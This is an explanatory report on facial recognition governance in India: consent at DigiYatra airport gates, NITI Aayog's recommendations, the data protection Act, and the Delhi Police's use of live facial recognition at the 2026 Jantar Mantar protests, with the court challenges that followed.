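In August 2023 the ministry told the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), in reply to requests under the Right to Information Act, that "Digi Yatra is not mandatory" and that manual gates remained open. IFF advised passengers, in a know-your-rights sheet, to show a copy of the reply to any security staff who insisted on enrolling them.

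By early 2024 many passengers were reporting such pressure. The India Forum cited a survey of 21,000 domestic passengers flying from Delhi by LocalCircles, an online polling platform. About 29% had signed up without realising it, and only 15% had used the service knowing its benefits. LocalCircles polls its own users, so the true share of passengers signed up unknowingly could be quite different, but even a much lower share would be a serious problem for a scheme whose legal basis is consent.

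Jyotiraditya Scindia, then the civil aviation minister, answered that DigiYatra was voluntary and required consent, Business Standard reported. According to Verma, Scindia and the DigiYatra Foundation's chief executive, Suresh Khadakbhavi, acknowledged the problem and promised to train staff. IFF was not satisfied and asked for DigiYatra to be completely withdrawn from airports.

Complaints continued after the promise. In July 2024 SFLC.in (2024) wrote to the ministry about passengers being forced to enrol or enrolled without their knowledge, and about airports with too few ordinary gates for people who refuse. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Digi Yatra FRT Data* (2024) records that the following month a member of the upper house of Parliament asked why passengers "are made to go through it, without consent".

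Khadakbhavi later rejected the charge of surveillance, telling MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, "You come by your own free will to that particular checkpoint." The contrast with a street camera is fair, since a DigiYatra passenger at least knows where the camera is. But anyone who wants to fly has to enter the terminal, so passengers have a real choice only if an ordinary gate is open nearby and staff are willing to point it out.

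### Audits and the right to information

Passengers cannot use the Right to Information (RTI) Act to demand records from the Digi Yatra Foundation, which operates the system. The ministry told the news site MediaNama that the Act does not cover the Foundation because it is a non-profit body of participating airports, according to Biometric Update's *India's government says Digi Yatra biometric system not covered under information law*. The Foundation defends this status as a way to ensure "focused governance and flexibility".

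Verma called it a circumvention of the Act, because public institutions hold 26% of the Foundation's shares. The Act also covers bodies that the government controls or substantially finances, so neither the shareholding nor the Foundation's status as a company settles whether it is covered. The ministry remains subject to the Act, which is how IFF obtained the reply on voluntary use, but the ministry can disclose only the records it holds or can get.

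The government says audits fill this gap. In *Privacy Policy of DigiYatra* (2024), the Ministry of Civil Aviation's written answer to Parliament, junior minister V.K. Singh denied that the system held sensitive data without robust legal safeguards, and pointed first to its privacy-by-design architecture. Lokmat Times (2024) reported that he also said agencies approved by CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity response team, audit and certify DigiYatra. Verma replied that the reports are not public and that the government has exempted CERT-In from the RTI Act. Even a published security audit might not cover the matters in dispute, such as how often gates wrongly reject passengers or how often agencies ask for data.

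### Growth and new uses

None of this has slowed DigiYatra's growth. In December 2024 the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2024) reported more than 8 million downloads and operation at 24 airports. By November 2026 the system had more than 26.5 million users and had handled over 110 million journeys at 39 airports, with 25 more to follow by 2027, according to IANS's *Digi Yatra trials for international passengers begin at 7 airports* (2026). The DigiYatra Foundation's target of 80% adoption by 2028 could make manual entry harder, because airports will have less reason to staff ordinary gates as fewer people use them.

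DigiYatra's uses are also expanding. In the November trials, Indian citizens with electronic passports can use it on some international flights, though they must still carry their documents and go through immigration. In 2024 the DigiYatra Foundation was considering its use for hotel check-in and entry to gated public spaces, according to Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra keeps expanding, learns from growing pains*. In June 2026 the foundation was still exploring uses outside aviation, according to Travel Turtle's *Digi Yatra crosses 100 Million usages*.

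These plans fit IFF's broad idea of function creep, but they don't show that anyone has reused passengers' data without permission. If people can freely decline at a hotel, the harm is modest. The agency-sharing clause is more worrying, because passengers cannot decline a transfer to the police and may never learn of it.

### An airport as a test for police searches

DigiYatra was a reasonable test of advice on notices, retention periods and complaints, but a poor test of principles meant for the police. Passengers enrol themselves, face the camera in good light and can fall back on a document check if the match fails, while a person on a police watch list has none of these advantages. In August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to examine facial recognition at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, where petitioners allege "continuous and pervasive biometric surveillance". Hindustan Times'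 *SC to examine legality of facial recognition, biometric surveillance at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reports that the petitioners want the authorities to disclose which technologies and databases they used.

Even a perfect result at an airport would reveal little about police searches, though NITI Aayog could defend starting with DigiYatra because a new framework needs an easy trial before a difficult one. Failures at airports are more informative. If airport staff enrol people without clear consent when the alternative is simply another queue, a principle without penalties is unlikely to restrain an officer looking for a suspect.

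The case study touched on policing in one clause, on sharing data with security agencies. NITI Aayog could have used it to work out which officers may request a passenger's facial data, for which offences, with whose approval, and whether the passenger must ever be told. Instead, it left an ethics committee to draft those rules.

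## What became of the recommendations, 2023 to 2026

After comments closed, NITI Aayog's facial recognition draft went through at least two more versions, a white paper in June 2023 and a research paper in April 2024, which NITI Aayog posted online that summer. Meanwhile, NITI Aayog distanced itself from the contents. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Adopting the Framework* (2024) carries a disclaimer that responsibility for the findings and opinions "completely rests" with Vidhi, although the introduction still presents the paper as the third in NITI Aayog's series. A ministry could already have ignored the recommendations in 2022 because NITI Aayog only gives advice, and by 2024 it could add that NITI Aayog did not stand behind them.

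### The 2024 version

One edit that bears directly on police cameras removed the 2022 draft's remark that cameras can capture faces covertly. The later text mentions only capture "at a remote distance". Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Adopting the Framework* (2023) already had the milder wording and the disclaimer, so both changes date from the first seven months after the draft. The edit matters because the introduction makes consent a condition of using the technology, and nobody can consent to a camera they don't know about, whereas a person can notice a distant camera and walk away.

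IFF's six recommendations left no visible mark on the 2024 paper's summary, introduction or outline.

| IFF's recommendation | Summary, introduction and outline of the 2024 paper |
| --- | --- |
| Ban police use | No ban; the stated aim is "clear checks and balances" |
| Ban emotion recognition | No mention |
| Set out which public uses are allowed | A general test of consent, public interest and "constitutional morality", but no list of permitted uses |
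| Revise the advice on explainable systems | The abbreviations include LIME, a method for estimating which parts of an input influenced a model's output |
| Add provisions against function creep | No heading of its own; the nearest is an annex on control over one's own data |
| Revise the data protection advice | The abbreviations include the Personal Data Protection Bill, which the government withdrew in August 2022, but not the 2023 Act |

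Vidhi came closest to what IFF wanted in its general test, which is that greater efficiency alone should not justify facial recognition. This is a useful rule for an airport or a welfare office. But the same passage repeats the 2022 draft's line that the technology should never become mandatory, so IFF probably had little influence on it. Vidhi also left in a statement that the 2021 papers came out "last year", which suggests that nobody revised the text thoroughly.

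### What the data protection Act requires

NITI Aayog had counted on a data protection law to supply the penalties and remedies that its principles lacked. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. An organisation that decides how to use personal data must have the person's consent or rely on one of the "legitimate uses" listed in the Act. It must also explain what it collects and why, keep the data secure, report breaches, and erase data it no longer needs. People can ask to see, correct or erase their data, and can take unresolved complaints to a new Data Protection Board, which can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees.

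Most of these duties are not yet in force. The government issued the rules in November 2025, and the provisions setting up the Board applied at once. Those on consent managers (services through which people can manage their permissions) apply after a year, and most of the other duties and rights apply after 18 months, in May 2027.

The Act could make a real difference to DigiYatra. Consent will have to be free, specific and informed, and given through a clear affirmative action. If a passenger complains that airport staff enrolled them without asking, the organisation responsible will have to prove that it gave notice and obtained consent. For such a passenger, the 2022 paper only recommended that DigiYatra set up a complaints process.

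People whom the police scan get much less protection. Parliament kept the Union government's power to exempt agencies of its choice, which IFF had objected to in the 2022 bill. It also extended the exemption to data that an exempt agency passes on to the Union government. A separate exemption covers any processing needed to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence, and the police can rely on it without being named by the government. They must still protect the data against breaches, but they don't have to notify the people they search for or let them correct a mistaken entry.

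Two other parts of the Act fall short of what NITI Aayog asked for. It wanted "rigorous standards" for biometric data, but the Act treats facial data like any other personal data. NITI Aayog also wanted remedies, but penalties under the Act go to the government, not to the person harmed. Once fully in force, the Act will also remove an older provision under which companies could owe compensation for negligently handling sensitive data.

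The rules also let officials require an organisation to hand over personal data for reasons such as state security, and forbid the organisation to tell the person concerned if disclosure would harm that interest. Sharing airline passengers' data with security agencies therefore has a firmer legal basis than it had under the DigiYatra policy, but it still does not require independent approval.

### The 2025 AI governance guidelines

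The government also decided against a general law on AI. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines, based on seven "sutras", or principles, including "innovation over restraint". The sutras came from a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, rather than from NITI Aayog's list, though the two overlap on fairness, accountability and safety.

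The ministry's committee did not propose a new law. It argued mainly that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumers and crime already covered many of the risks, and that early regulation could hold back innovation. It preferred voluntary codes and technical standards, with targeted amendments where existing law had gaps. A draft from January 2025 had taken much the same approach. IFF criticised that draft in March 2025, but the final guidelines still relied on existing law and voluntary measures.

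The first reason is strong where a law already applies. A company that misleads its customers with an AI system is breaking consumer law, and a second statute might only add paperwork. The reason is much weaker for police facial recognition, because India has no dedicated statute for it and the data protection Act largely exempts the police.

### Live facial recognition at Jantar Mantar

In July 2026 the Delhi Police used live facial recognition at a large student protest over leaked question papers for NEET, the national medical entrance exam. A youth movement called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) had begun a sit-in at Jantar Mantar around 20 June, and clashes broke out when police stopped a march towards Parliament on 20 July. The Week (2026) reported that the police then put four facial recognition units at the site's main entry and exit points to identify wanted people and repeat offenders.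 By 25 July the police were reporting more than 2,500 matches with people who had criminal records.

According to The News Minute (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs told Parliament in 2025 that the system operates under a police order of 9 June 2022, which lets police use it to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". The police gave themselves this purpose, which is much broader than tracing missing children.

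Nobody outside the police seems to know how many faces the system searches. The News Minute found figures of 20,000, about 300,000 and about 350,000 records in reports from 2025 onwards. A 2019 Indian Express investigation described a separate collection of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" compiled from protest footage.

The uncertainty about the database makes the police's count of matches harder to interpret. Suppose 10,000 people pass the cameras once, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, as in the earlier watch-list example. Even if nobody in the database attended, the system would wrongly match about 200 people with 20,000 records and about 2,950 with 350,000. The police have not published an error rate, so the real one could be much lower or higher. But a total in the thousands does not by itself show that thousands of people with criminal records were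 there.

IFF wrote to the police commissioner about the surveillance and filed requests for records under the Right to Information Act, while others brought the court challenges. IFF had learned through earlier requests that the police had carried out no privacy assessment for Delhi's Safe City camera project, part of a network that IFF says has about 25,000 cameras.

### The two petitions

Aishe Ghosh, a former president of the JNU students' union, petitioned the Delhi High Court, alleging that police filmed protesters continuously from 20 June, including while they ate, rested and sought medical help, and threatened to send the pictures to parents and colleges. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, appearing for the police, called the case "luxury litigation" and argued that police routinely record protests at Jantar Mantar to maintain order and that hundreds of protesters post their own videos.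 This is a reasonable answer to a complaint about ordinary filming but a poor one to a complaint about facial recognition, since a protester's video doesn't connect the people in it to police records. The judges asked whether the police had any standard procedure for protest sites.

A. A. Rahim, a Communist Party of India (Marxist) member of the upper house of Parliament, petitioned the Supreme Court on 28 July. In *Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, Rahim (2026) alleges that police ran live facial recognition through a surveillance vehicle and smart glasses worn by officers. Rahim also alleges that they took protesters' fingerprints at random and checked them against a national database without arresting anyone. The court has not made findings on these claims. The police have admitted using facial recognition but dispute that it amounted to mass surveillance.

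Rahim attached NITI Aayog's 2022 paper only as evidence that the government's own think tank knew about biased training data, secrecy, weak privacy protection and the lack of a complaints system. The legal grounds rest on the constitutional rights to equality, free speech, peaceful assembly, life and privacy, and on the Puttaswamy test, rather than on the seven principles.

Rahim has a strong argument that a police order does not meet the test's first requirement, a basis in law. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022 lets police take measurements from people they have arrested, convicted people and a few other groups, but not from everyone at a lawful protest. The government could cite *Malak Singh v. State of Punjab and Haryana* (1981), in which the Supreme Court accepted discreet surveillance of habitual offenders within narrow limits. Rahim cites the same case to argue that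 police must have grounds to suspect a particular person, whereas these cameras checked everybody.

Proportionality is more contested. The Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that criminals had infiltrated the protest and that violence had injured more than 280 officers, so the police had a serious reason to look for dangerous people. Rahim replies that barricades, entry checks and ordinary video would have been enough. Searching a list of people wanted for violent crimes might still be easier to justify than searching every record the police hold, and the court can't judge this without knowing what the database contains.

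Rahim's main request is that police stop using facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law authorising it. This is close to the JNU group's first moratorium but limited to protests, and it falls short of IFF's permanent ban. If the court refuses, Rahim wants an impact assessment before each deployment. Rahim also asks that protesters be able to find out whether the system matched them and at what score, have their data deleted, and appeal to an independent authority. NITI Aayog had recommended some similar measures, such as risk assessments and an ombudsman, but a court order would make them binding on the police.

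On 13 August the Supreme Court grouped the petition with earlier ones on the protests, as The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reported. It also issued notice to the Union government and the police commissioner, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026).

### The police reply

The police told the court that they had used the system only to find people with criminal records and had identified 2,873 of them between 20 and 26 July, according to Bar and Bench's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said officers checked a person's identity and presence before taking any action on a match, as Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* reported. They also denied keeping profiles of peaceful protesters without criminal records.

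This reply concerns the people the system identified, but Rahim's complaint is also about everyone it scanned. The software has to compare every face with the database to find the people with criminal records. The police could fairly argue that the intrusion is small if a face produces no match and the system deletes the data immediately, much like an officer looking over a crowd for a wanted man. But that argument depends on a rule requiring deletion, and Rahim cites a press report in which a senior officer said that police followed no retention guidelines at the protests.

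The 2,873 were also a more mixed group than "criminals" suggests. Police sources told NDTV that 989 had records for serious crimes such as murder, rape and robbery (*Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters*). The other 1,884 were grouped under "other offences", according to *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary of the police affidavit and a newspaper investigation by the exam-preparation site Civilsdaily. The affidavit did not separate people who had been convicted from those police had only accused or named in a case.

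In September the newspaper investigation found that at least 25 of the people flagged at the protest were in jail at the time, as Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reported. According to Civilsdaily, the reporters had checked records for 205 people, nearly all accused of murder, attempted murder or rape, and found the 25 in Delhi's prisons. That is about 12% of the sample. The software may have confused their faces with other people's, or the database may have had photographs attached to the wrong names.

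The true error rate in that sample was probably higher than 12%, because the check could only catch mistakes involving prisoners. If half of the comparable people in the database were in jail, and the system was equally likely to confuse a protester with a prisoner or with a free person, the 25 false matches found would be half of about 50, or roughly a quarter of the sample. The figure of half is only an assumption. The result also can't be applied to all 2,873, since people accused of murder are more likely to be in jail than people accused of lesser crimes.

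### From a match to a criminal case

In its interim order of 28 July in *Shailendra Mani Tripathi versus Union of India & Ors* (2026), the Supreme Court of India barred coercive measures against protesting students but withheld that protection from people "with criminal antecedents". A criminal record therefore had legal consequences even before the court considered whether the scanning was lawful. The court also told the authorities to preserve footage and protesters' digital data and keep them out of the public domain. This protects evidence of police violence, but it also requires the police to keep the data that Rahim wants deleted.

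On 31 August the police asked to drop 13 first information reports (FIRs), the documents that open criminal investigations, as The New Indian Express' *SC to hear Delhi Police plea to quash 13 FIRs* (2026) reported. They also asked to register a new one against the 2,873. The court agreed the next day, closing the protest cases across India but allowing one new FIR against the people on the list, limited to bodily harm and destruction of property. According to Prokerala's *SC quashes FIRs over July 20-25 student protests across country* (2026), the court said that those affected could still seek other legal remedies and that its order was not a precedent.

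"We don't say they are offenders," the Chief Justice said, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India*. Vrinda Grover, a lawyer at the hearing, pointed out that the police had only preliminary evidence that these people were present, and none that they had committed an offence there. The dates support this. The police compiled the list over a week, and Civilsdaily reports that the system flagged all 25 prisoners between 24 and 26 July. Even a correct match on 25 July would not show who attacked an officer during the march on 20 July.

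Another lawyer, N. Hariharan, asked for the names, and the court told the government to file the list. On 9 October, Hindustan Times' *Delhi Police files new FIR against 2,800 people with criminal antecedents* (2026) reported that police had registered the new case against about 2,800 people and had found that 25 of the original 2,873 were in jail. The September order had let the new case go ahead without deciding whether the police could lawfully scan the crowd.
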